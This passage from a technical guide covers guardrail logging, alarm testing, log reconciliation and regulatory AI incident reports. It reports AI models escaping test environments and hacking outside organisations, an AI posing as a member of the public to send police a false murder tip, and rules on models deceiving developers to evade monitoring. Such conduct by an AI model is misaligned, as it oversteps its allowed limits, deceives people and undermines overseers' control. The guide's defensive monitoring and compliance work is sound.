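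**Blocked conversations** also make rates hard to compare, because nobody knows how they would have continued. Suppose the old guardrail ended each conversation at the first violation, while the new one rewrites the reply and lets the customer continue. An angry customer who used to produce one flag may now produce five. Double running on single messages can't reveal this, because both detectors see the same messages. As with repeated refusals, counting conversations with at least one flag avoids the problem.

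**Rare, severe events** produce too few cases for a useful ratio. If the old detector flags four bomb threats in the sample, the new one flags six, and both flag three of them, the ratio is 1.5 with an interval of roughly 0.7 to 3.3. Anderson and colleagues generally withheld a ratio if either count was below 20 deaths. The shop could run both detectors on all traffic for such categories, but for the rarest ones it would do better to have someone read every case and publish the raw counts.

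If the detector flags nothing in 20,000 requests, the real flag rate could still be as high as 0.015%, or 150 flags a day. If the detector catches only one harmful request in five, those 150 flags could mean 750 harmful requests a day. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines AI judges that monitor customer transactions, concludes that a measured rate of zero sets no limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked some cases.

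Uncertainty also builds up over repeated changes. If the shop replaces its detector every month and each ratio is as precise as the first, a comparison across twelve changes would have an uncertainty range from about 26% below the estimate to 35% above it. A shop that changes detectors this often should keep one fixed reference detector and run it on a small random sample every month. The reference detector will increasingly miss new kinds of abuse, so it can't replace the current one, but its flag rates will be comparable from month to month.

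### How to publish a break

A break in series is a point after which a statistic is measured differently, so that earlier and later values aren't directly comparable. The shop follows five rules when it publishes one:

1. **Mark the date.** The chart has a vertical line at the switch, with the old and new detector and policy versions beside it. The line that connects the monthly values stops there and starts again.
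2. **Show both series for the overlap.** Readers can then see the size of the jump for themselves.
3. **Publish the ratio with its interval.** The note also gives the sample size, the dates, the share of requests that the guardrail checked, and any language or category with a clearly different ratio.
4. **Keep the original figures.** Adjusted values go in a separate column, because a better ratio may replace them later.
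5. **Never splice silently.** If the shop multiplies the old figures by 1.25 to make a smooth line, the chart has to state this.

The resulting table is short:

| Period | Old detector | New detector | New detector on the old basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 1.20% | | |
| Overlap, 20,000 requests | 1.20% | 1.50% | |
| After the switch | | 1.41% | 1.13% (1.03% to 1.23%) |

The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Comparing Causes of Death between Years* uses a similar layout for the ICD change. For each cause, it lists the actual 1999 deaths, the actual 1998 deaths and the 1998 deaths adjusted to the new basis. Adjusting the old figures is more convenient when the new method will stay in use for years. Adjusted this way, the shop's old rate of 1.2% would become 1.5%, with a range of 1.38% to 1.64%. The new rate of 1.41% is within that range, so the conclusion is the same.

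### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The post warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the measured rates of such rare events, and that future figures may not be directly comparable. A footnote explains that the system has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases. However, the post gives no sensitivity, specificity or interval for either rate, so a reader can't work out how large the error might be.

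The error could be large. OpenAI doesn't explain how it converted flagged conversations into a share of users, but if 0.07% were a plain flag rate and the detector's sensitivity were 80%, the true rate would be about 0.075% with a specificity of 99.99% and 0.025% with a specificity of 99.95%. Telling those two specificities apart would take tens of thousands of labelled harmless cases. Human labels are uncertain too. Clinicians who rated the model's responses to such conversations agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

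OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable responses in mental health conversations by an estimated 65% in recent production traffic, compared with the August 15 version. This is a better basis for comparison than two separately published rates, because the post describes both versions using the same definitions. The post doesn't give the two underlying rates or the number of conversations, so readers can't check whether the mix of conversations also changed.

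Since then, OpenAI has worked on helping ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm and harm to others that become clear only over time. If the company's measurements use the same improvements, its next estimate of suicidal users could rise even if users are no more distressed. To make the two estimates comparable, OpenAI would have to run the October 2025 method and the new one on the same week of conversations and publish both results.

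## Testing that incident detection still works and old logs can still be searched

An alarm can fail unnoticed months before anyone needs it, whereas anyone reading a chart can see a break in it. The shop's alarm should go off at 781 interventions an hour, against an average of 521. The shop runs five kinds of test on the alarm and repeats the first two after every schema change.

| Test | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
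|---|---|---|
| Synthetic events through the live system | A break anywhere between the guardrail and the engineer's phone | Poor detection of messages unlike the test messages |
| Replay of past incidents | A rule that no longer fires for a known incident | New kinds of incident, and old ones that nobody found |
| Alarm on missing data | A logging service that stops | The loss of a small share of records |
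| Limits on empty and unknown values | Values that a query or mapping doesn't cover | Values that are valid but wrong |
| Count reconciliation | Records lost or duplicated on the way to the log store | Requests that the guardrail never checked |

### Synthetic events

Every hour, a program sends ten messages from a test customer's account, one for each kind of intervention. In one message, the test customer asks for the address of another invented customer, which the guardrail should remove from the reply. In another, the test customer asks the returns agent for a refund large enough to need approval. The program then looks for ten records with the expected `outcome` and `action_taken`, and alerts an engineer if any is missing after five minutes.

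Each record has a `synthetic` label so that charts and reports can leave the record out. The label belongs in the core of the schema because everything that reads the logs depends on it. A chart that ignored it would show 12,740 interventions a day instead of 12,500. The guardrail's checks must not use the label, or they might treat the tests differently from customers' messages.

The alarm, unlike the charts, counts synthetic events. Once a month and after every schema change, the program sends 270 of them during an announced hour, which raises the total in an average hour to 791 and should trigger a call to the on-call engineer. This test can also catch an outdated phone number, which running the alarm's query by hand would not.

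Faults on a single server are harder to find with test messages. If a server handles 2% of traffic, it will receive about five of the day's 240 test messages. Five missing records could be mistaken for random loss unless the program also logs which server handled each message.

### Replaying past incidents

The shop keeps the records and texts of past attacks as test cases, replacing customers' details with invented ones. It can replay either the records or the texts, and the results may differ.

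Suppose an engineer rewrites the alarm to count only the outcome `stopped`. In a March attack, the old guardrail blocked 1,000 messages in an hour. Translated into the new schema, those records become 1,000 `stopped` events, and the alarm goes off. But when the engineer runs the March texts through the new guardrail, it blocks 560, rewrites 320 and refers 120 to staff. The alarm counts only the 560, too few to set it off. Replaying old records tests only the alarm's query, so after a guardrail change the shop also has to run the old texts through the new guardrail. It also replays an ordinary week to check that the alarm does not go off.

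Even if the alarm goes off for all 12 incidents in the set, the set is so small that the alarm could still miss up to about 22% of similar incidents, at 95% confidence. The set also contains only incidents that someone noticed, so the shop should add any it learned about through a complaint.

### Missing data and unknown values

The shop's missing-data alarm goes off when the number of records in an hour falls below half the usual number for the same hour in previous weeks. This catches a crashed logging service, but it would not have caught the loss of COVID-19 records in England, because only roughly 29% of cases were missing.

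For rare events, a heartbeat works better than an alarm that goes off when a day has no events. A heartbeat is a record that the guardrail writes every minute, even when there is nothing to report. The guardrail itself has to write it, because a heartbeat from the logging program would show only that the logging program works. If the returns agent pauses three refunds on an average day, a day without any has a probability of about 5%, so an alarm for an empty day would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Waiting for three empty days in a row cuts the probability to about one in 8,000, but a real fault can then go unnoticed for three days.

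The shop already raises an alarm when more than 1% of interventions are `unknown`. Similar limits on other fields should apply to each producer separately. If the returns agent writes 2% of all records and stops filling in `policy_version`, the overall share of empty values is only 2%, but the agent's own share is 100%. A sudden fall in the share of `unknown` values should also be investigated, since someone may have mapped them all to `none`. These limits can't detect a valid code with the wrong meaning, such as the Llama Guard code that changed from self-harm to hate.

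### Reconciling two counts

Each guardrail server keeps its own counter of interventions. For one day, the counters add up to 12,500, but the log store contains 11,900 records, which is 600 (4.8%) fewer. The store's hourly average has fallen to 496, so interventions would have to rise by 58% instead of 50% to set off the alarm.

The engineer first checks that both counts cover the same events. Both use days in universal time and leave out synthetic events. Repeating the query a day later still gives 11,900, so the records are not merely late. The counter could also be the one at fault, for example if it counted a retried check twice, but here each count has a distinct `event_id` behind it. The engineer then splits both counts by intervention:

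| `action_taken` | Guardrail | Log store | Missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `block` | 7,000 | 6,860 | 140 | 2% |
| `rewrite` | 4,000 | 3,570 | 430 | 10.8% |
| `human_review` | 1,500 | 1,470 | 30 | 2% |
| Total | 12,500 | 11,900 | 600 | 4.8% |

The uneven shares suggest two causes. At 2%, only 80 rewrites would be missing, so something else has removed another 350. Because the servers keep a list of identifiers for seven days, the engineer can find the exact records:

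```sql
SELECT g.server, g.action_taken, COUNT(*) AS missing
FROM guardrail_ids AS g
LEFT JOIN guardrail_events AS e ON e.event_id = g.event_id
WHERE e.event_id IS NULL
GROUP BY 1, 2
```

One server accounts for 250 of the missing records and has none in the log store. It still runs an old release that writes `intervention` without `action_taken`, and the log collector rejects its records. The other 350 come from every server, and all of them are rewrites of long replies. The largest record in the store is just under 8 kilobytes, which suggests that the collector has a size limit. Such a limit is most likely to drop the records of the worst leaks, because a rewrite record lists every passage that a detector flagged, and a reply with dozens of customers' addresses produces a very large record.

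Other causes leave other patterns:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The gap appears around midnight and reverses the next day | The two systems divide days differently |
| The gap grows in the busiest hours | A buffer fills up and discards records |
| One kind of intervention is missing entirely | The collector rejects a new value |
| The same share is missing everywhere | Someone has turned on sampling |
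| The log store has more records than the guardrail counted | Duplicates, or a counter that restarted at zero |

A full buffer is especially serious because it loses the most records during an attack. The engineer runs the comparison in both directions because totals alone can hide part of a problem. A gap of 600, for example, could mean that 900 records disappeared and 300 others arrived twice under new identifiers. The shop investigates any gap above 0.1% that remains after a day, and any missing record of a threat against a person. If the servers still have the lost records, the engineer can reload them under their original identifiers.

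Collecting the counts may take some work. ExecutiveGov's summary of NIST's report on its 2025 monitoring workshops lists fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure among the main obstacles.

Both counts leave out any conversation that the guardrail never checked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also said the discovery made other unknown issues of this kind more likely. It had left those platforms out of its February risk report, and later raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

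A third count, of all model calls, would reveal a gap like this. It should come from a source such as the computing bill, because the safety team's list of products could omit the same platform that the guardrail doesn't cover.

### The October 2026 key practices

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies reported that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations' systems. On October 16, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA responded with guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for advanced AI.

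The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, although they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. In its announcement, NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organisation that uses these systems to adopt them.

The guidance defines two kinds of event:

- In a **control incident**, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures, which can be explicit or implicit, define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside.
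- A **near-miss** did not become a control incident, but there was a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk that it would.

Suppose the shop's returns agent pays a large refund without the required approval. If the agent did so unprompted, this could be a control incident. If a customer had hidden an instruction in a message, the action would count as instructed under the guidance, and the attack would be the primary cause. The intervention record could be identical in both cases, so an investigator needs the conversation and the links to earlier steps to tell them apart. If the guardrail had paused the payment in time, the event might have been a near-miss. The shop can find near-misses only if it also logs actions that never went through.

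NSA's announcement describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A team using this shorter description would leave out incidents contained within a test system, which the guidance includes. If the shop adds a category for control incidents, its data contract should quote the guidance's full definition and state its version, 1.0. The guidance also calls for organisations to set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses. Because it lists severity scores as an area for future work, any scores the shop chooses now also need a version number.

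Practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity, and practice 4 is to validate and secure the monitors. The preparation steps include sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, running drills that include detection and reporting, and working with independent outside auditors. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance also warns against relying only on other AI systems to monitor agents. According to Johnson, the president of the evaluation group METR told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on such systems because there is too much data for people to read. The shop's synthetic events and daily reconciliation need no AI judge, so they can provide a separate check at little cost.

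Practice 5 is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and practice 6 is to mitigate and shut down the undesired activity. The agencies intend organisations to apply the practices continuously, so the numbering doesn't mean a shutdown should wait until the evidence is complete.

On May 14, 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents, including attacks on AI systems, misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the resulting report, IR 8621, which lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for further work. The report also calls for clearer responsibilities among the companies that develop models, those that deploy them, and users. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to cybersecurity incidents.

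A company that deploys someone else's model can't wait for that work to finish. In slides that NIST hosts, Amazon Web Services (2026) reports that customers lack prompt and reply logs, model version histories and records of agents' decisions, and warns that evidence not collected before an incident "does not exist".

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. It posed as a member of the public and wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip in late September. It notified the police 81 days after the submission, on October 7, and planned to publish a report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide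 tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

Mitchell (2026) notes in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that the tip does not appear to have diverted police resources. The early coverage doesn't establish how Anthropic found the tip, so the case is not evidence for any particular method of detection. It does give a realistic idea of how long a company may need its logs.

If the shop's returns agent had sent the tip and no guardrail had stepped in, the shop would probably have deleted the text before late September, since it keeps few allowed conversations beyond 30 days. The model provider's copy might be gone too. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a consultant's guide, puts OpenAI's default retention for API data at 30 days. For agents that can contact outsiders, the shop should keep the text of every outgoing message for as long as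 it keeps the log record, which takes far less space than keeping every conversation.

Anthropic had already searched more than 141,000 past evaluation runs that summer and found three in which its models had hacked into other organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, July 31). That is about one incident in 47,000 runs. A search rule that wrongly selected 0.1% of harmless runs would return about 141 of them along with the three incidents, and a few people could read them all in days. If it wrongly selected 5%, they would have about 7,000 to read.

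### What a search through old logs requires

Suppose another company tells the shop in October that the returns agent filled in a form on that company's website in July. The shop has since replaced schema version 2.0 with 3.0 and policy version 14 with 16. Finding and explaining the event requires four things.

The current software has to load July's records, and the search has to cover both `intervention` and `action_taken`. The shop keeps sample records from every schema version and runs its standard searches on them before each release.

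**Archived schemas and policies.** An investigator needs the July versions of the data contract, policy text, detector instructions and category lists. The shop stores these with the logs and keeps them at least as long.

The other company knows only when the form arrived and what it contained. The shop has to use those details to find the `run_id`, and then the model, the tools and the customer's request. It therefore logs the destination of every outgoing message and any confirmation number. Time zones can mislead the search. A form submitted in Philadelphia at 9 p.m. on July 18 appears in a log kept in universal time at 1 a.m. on July 19.

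**Tamper evidence.** The training organisation SANS asks companies whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their evidence, or only say that they had found no sign of it. A hash chain helps with the first. Each record includes a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous record's hash:

```text
hash of record n = H(hash of record n − 1, contents of record n)
```

Changing or removing a July record makes the later hashes wrong. Each server can keep its own chain, and the shop can store the last hash of each day with an outside party so that even the shop can't replace the whole chain unnoticed. The open-source tool in *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) uses such a chain to let customers verify records that a vendor keeps. The method can't prove that a record was accurate when the guardrail wrote it, or that the guardrail recorded every event.

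Deleting a conversation doesn't break the chain, because the chain covers only the record's reference to it. When whole records expire after 184 days, verification can start from the last deposited hash before the oldest remaining record.

On December 3, 2026, the US Justice Department told prosecutors in a memo to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI system did and of the human instructions, decisions and warnings around it. According to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, the memo creates no new legal obligation and requires no particular way of keeping records. However, a company may have to justify an arrangement in which its model provider stores no prompts or replies.

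### Translating old records or rewriting them

The shop can make July's records searchable either by translating them whenever someone reads them or by converting the whole archive to the new schema. A database view can do the translation:

```sql
CREATE VIEW events_current AS
SELECT e.request_id, e.time, e.schema_version,
       COALESCE(m.outcome, 'unknown') AS outcome
FROM guardrail_events AS e
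LEFT JOIN outcome_map AS m
  ON m.schema_version = e.schema_version
 AND m.old_value = COALESCE(NULLIF(e.action_taken, 'unknown'),
                            e.intervention, e.decision)
```

The table `outcome_map` maps each old value to its current outcome, such as `block` from version 1.0 to `stopped`. The original records stay unchanged, but searches are slower, and someone has to maintain and test the table for every version.

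Rewriting the archive makes later searches simple and fast, but mistakes become permanent once the shop deletes the originals. If the conversion program wrongly turned `other_model` into `none`, at 900 such interventions a day, 90 days of records would contain 81,000 interventions that look exactly like the 89 million requests that passed unchanged. If the logs were instead translated when read, the engineer would correct one row of the table and repeat the search. Rewriting also invalidates the hash chain, and an investigator can no longer tell a value that the guardrail wrote in July from one that a program inferred in October.

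If searches through the view are too slow, the shop can make a converted copy and keep the originals. The log is small enough that the shop can afford to store both. At 50,000 records a second, converting all 184 million would take about an hour. Each converted record should include the version of the conversion program, and the shop can delete and rebuild the copy whenever it finds a mistake.

A team has to convert old logs if the only software that can read them will soon be unavailable. It should still keep the original files and their hashes so that someone can check the conversion later. Neither converting logs nor keeping them in their original format updates the judgments they contain, since `no_violation` under policy version 14 still means only that the guardrail found no violation of version 14.

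The shop can use the synthetic events to test the archive, because it knows exactly what it sent on any day in the past six months. Every quarter, an engineer who did not write the search picks a day under each old schema version and tries to find all 240 events and the policy that applied to each. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) describes a similar standard in CISA's August 2026 guidance for federal agencies, which is whether an organisation can use its logs when an attack comes.

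## Filling in regulators' incident reports from the logs

Finding the records of an incident doesn't settle whether a company has to report it. That depends on which law applies, what the law counts as an incident and when the company learned of it. As of December 2026, five reporting duties matter most to companies that develop AI:

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
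| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice, December 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | August 2, 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | January 1, 2026 |
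| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |

The comparison of the three state laws comes from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), which adds that no US federal law clearly requires such reports.

None of the five duties applies to the online shop, because it did not train the model behind its assistant and the assistant is not a high-risk system. The shop can still fill in the forms for practice.

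### The two duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73, a provider has to report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than the deadlines in the table. It may send an incomplete report first, but then has to investigate. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the provider has to inform the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could obscure the cause. For example, a company would have to tell them before retraining a faulty detector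 as part of its investigation.

The report goes to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) in the country where the incident occurred. Under the July 2026 amendments, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's AI Office instead receives the reports for systems it now supervises. These are most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms.

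Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, because the amendments did not postpone it. They did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, which now take effect on the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as the logging duties. Until then, the reporting duty appears to cover no systems, so the law firm Pinsent Masons counts incident reporting among the delayed duties.

The guidance on Article 73 is not final either. The Act required it by August 2, 2025, and the Commission published a draft and a reporting template on September 26 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). A Commission notice reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the guidance among the texts planned for 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

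The draft would exclude many events that a safety log records. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that a breach of fundamental rights would count only if it significantly interfered with those rights on a large scale, a threshold meant to prevent a flood of reports. Whether property damage is serious would depend on its economic impact, the property's cultural significance, and how permanent the damage was. The draft is broader on causation, since an indirect link is enough (Latham & Watkins, 2025).

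Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and the draft guidance doesn't apply to it. The National Law Review notes that the amendments didn't change its timetable. The article requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance.

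act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out what the code asks for. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It then sends an update every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It keeps the documentation for at least five years.

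The first report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the provider's response and any recommendations to the authorities. Later reports add a root cause analysis, which includes the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. They also add related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The Commission published a template for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal remarks that the template lacks a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, although one would expect it to have one. The Article 73 template has such a field, with five options. A company that files under Article 55 should therefore store the stage of each report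 itself.

### What California counts as an incident

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
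3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The report requires only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more can file an amended report. The 24-hour notice goes to the appropriate authority for the danger, such as the police. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

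Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from the state's emergency services office, links to a portal that accepts confidential reports from developers and members of the public. The shop could therefore use it to report an incident involving its supplier's model, although it has no duty to.

### Why legal categories don't belong in the log

If a developer added a true-or-false field named `serious_incident` to the log to produce reports automatically, the rule for filling it in could mark events that aren't serious incidents. Suppose the rule treated every disclosure of another customer's data as a breach of fundamental rights. The field would have marked all 6,300 privacy violations that the guardrail found on the first day of policy version 15. Under the draft guidance, probably none of them would count as serious incidents, because the guardrail removed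 the addresses before anyone saw them.

The definitions also differ between laws, and sometimes within one. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition for incident reports covers a theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury. The definition for protecting whistleblowers also covers one that leads to property damage. An employee could therefore have legal protection for raising an incident that the company doesn't have to report, so the log needs a separate field for each definition.

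The guardrail writes its record in a fraction of a second, but the harm that makes an incident serious may come days later and outside the system. An automatic label could also create legal trouble. If the log contains `serious_incident: true` on November 3, a regulator could argue that the company was aware of the incident from that day, even if no one had read the record.

The best argument for the field is speed, because a 24-hour or 72-hour deadline leaves little time to sort through records. The shop can get most of that benefit from a review queue based on facts. For example, it can send a case to an investigator when a complaint mentions an injury and the log shows that the assistant looked up someone else's order. Staff can then see where to look first without drawing a legal conclusion.

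The legal definitions go in a report mapping, which is a versioned set of rules that turns internal log fields into the fields of an outside incident report. Part of the shop's mapping for Article 73 looks like this:

```yaml
mapping: eu-article-73
mapping_version: 3
template_version: 1.0.0
legal_text: AI Act as amended in July 2026
reads_log_schemas: ["2.0", "3.0"]
fields:
  date_of_incident:
    from: [guardrail_events.time, incident.harm_time]
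  date_of_detection:
    from: incident.confirmed_time
  awareness_of_reportability:
    from: incident.reportable_decision_time
  software_version:
    from: [guardrail_events.model_version, guardrail_events.policy_version]
  classification:
    decided_by: person
  cause:
    decided_by: person
```

The `incident` fields come from a separate incident file. An investigator opens this file when a case looks serious and links it to the guardrail's records. The last two fields have no automatic source, so a named person decides how serious the incident was and what caused it, and records the reasons in the file. If the law changes, the shop writes a new version of the mapping and applies it to the same facts.

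### A leaked address

On November 3, 2026, a man asks the shop's assistant about his former partner's order. The assistant looks it up and includes her new address in its draft reply. The personal-data detector scores the draft at 0.64, below the threshold of 0.70, so the guardrail lets it through. On November 14 he goes to the address and injures her so badly that she needs surgery. Her sister writes to the shop two days later.

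The reply is one of more than 987,000 logged that day with the outcome `completed`. An investigator finds it by searching for lookups of the woman's order.

Suppose, for the exercise, that the assistant were a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is the draft template for Article 73. The shop would fill in its main fields like this:

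| Template field | The shop's entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving authority | The authority in the woman's country | Missing from the log; the investigator uses her delivery address |
| Date of incident | November 3 to November 14 | Log for the first date, investigation for the second |
| Date and time of detection | November 20 | Incident file |
| Awareness date of reportability | November 23 | Incident file, after a person's decision |
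| Type of report | Initial | Incident file |
| Classification | Harm to a person's health | A person's decision |
| EU database registration | None | Missing, because the shop never registered the assistant |
| Software version | `shop-model-b.3`, policy version 16 | Log |
| Description of the incident | The assistant disclosed an address, and the recipient used it to find and injure a customer | Log for the disclosure, investigation for the rest |
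| Estimated number of users affected | One confirmed, perhaps hundreds of other disclosures | Investigation, starting from logged scores |
| Remedial actions | The shop now blocks lookups of other people's orders | Release records |
| Possible root cause | The order tool did not check who was asking | Investigation |

The log completely fills in only one of these twelve fields and contributes to three others. Without it, though, the investigator would have had little to start from. The score shows that the detector ran and found something, and the link to the order lookup shows where the address came from. The investigator followed that link to the root cause, which was outside the guardrail.

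Several fields in the template fit a physical product better than an online service. The template has fields for a serial number, a batch number and a firmware version, but none for a policy or detector version. The shop puts the policy version next to the software version and repeats it in the description, in case the authority's system accepts only one value.

The number of users affected is the hardest figure to estimate. The shop has the text of every conversation from the past 30 days, and 27,000 replies from that period scored between 0.60 and 0.70. Reviewers read a random 500 of them and find four that gave a customer someone else's address. That suggests about 216 such disclosures, with a 95% interval of roughly 60 to 550. The true total could be higher, because the detector may also have scored some leaks below 0.60.

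The estimate fills in a field and may also change the legal classification. One leaked address is unlikely to count as a large-scale interference with fundamental rights, but several hundred might. The shop should therefore send the initial report without waiting for the reviewers, and update it when they finish.

California's form is much shorter:

| Required item | The shop's entry | Where it comes from |
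|---|---|---|
| Date | November 3, with the injury on November 14 | Log and investigation |
| Reasons the incident qualifies | None of the four definitions seems to fit | A person's decision |
| Short description | An AI assistant gave a customer's address to a man who then injured her | Investigation |
| Internal use of a frontier model? | No | Missing from the log |

The second item determines whether a report is needed, because only qualifying incidents must be reported. The only definition that comes close to fitting this incident is loss of control causing bodily injury. The law doesn't define "loss of control", but its ordinary meaning hardly covers an assistant doing what a user asked with a tool its developers had given it. The same facts could therefore require a report in the EU but not in California.

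The last item shows a gap in the schema, which marks synthetic events but doesn't distinguish customers' conversations from employees' use of the same assistant. The shop knows the answer from the man's account, but a field for the environment would save a lot of searching at a company that runs thousands of agents internally.

### When the deadline starts

The shop has a choice of starting points for the 15-day deadline:

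| What happened | Time (UTC) | Where the shop finds it | 15 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends the address | November 3, 14:05 | Guardrail log | |
| The man injures the woman | November 14, evening | Her sister's message | |
| The message arrives | November 16, 09:12 | Mail server | December 1 |
| An employee reads it | November 18, 10:40 | Support ticket | December 3 |
| An investigator finds the address in the reply | November 20, 16:30 | Incident file | December 5 |
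| A compliance officer judges a causal link likely | November 23, 11:00 | Incident file | December 8 |

The deadline can't run from November 3, because nobody at the shop knew about the injury before the message arrived. The Act's outer limit runs from the day the provider, or in some cases the company using the system, becomes aware of the serious incident, and which day that was depends on how one reads the Act. An employee knew about the injury on November 18. But an injury is a serious incident under the Act only if the AI system contributed to it, and the shop confirmed the system's contribution on November 20 at the earliest. Taylor Wessing says the deadlines start once the provider is aware of a potentially serious incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, which would support November 23.

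The safest course is to count from November 18 and file by December 3. A regulator is unlikely to let the shop count from its own legal conclusion, because the shop could then extend the deadline by taking longer to reach one. The shop can't safely ignore November 16 either, since leaving a message unread for two weeks would be a poor excuse for a late report.

New facts can shorten the deadline. Suppose the woman dies of her injuries on November 27. The 10-day limit for a death, counted from November 18, ends the next day, November 28. A lawyer might argue that the death starts a new period, but the shop can't rely on that. The shop should recalculate every deadline in the incident file whenever the classification changes.

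The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois will require exact times. If such a deadline ran from the investigator's discovery at 16:30 on Friday, November 20, it would end at 16:30 on Monday, five and a half hours after the compliance officer's decision. A file that held only the date would leave the deadline uncertain by up to a day. The EU template has a field for the "date and time" of detection but specifies a format with room only for a date. The shop should store the full date and time and let the mapping shorten it.

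When companies report incidents late, it is often because they waited to finish investigating. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, then took a month to tell the government, in an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Early notice is easier when a report separates what is known from what is still under investigation.

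### The Hugging Face breach under both laws

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models broke out of the test environment and into some systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This incident is the best-known test of the reporting laws so far, and the results differed from law to law.

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It did not meet three of the four definitions of a reportable incident, which require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Whether it met the fourth is less clear, because that definition requires deception but no actual harm. The definition excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, which may not include a test of hacking skills. The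 breach would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgment.

Logs can supply some of the facts for that judgment, such as what the evaluation was meant to test, which controls the agents got around, and whether the agents gave the monitoring system false information. If a developer logs only that a run "failed" or "escaped", nobody can apply the fourth definition to that run later.

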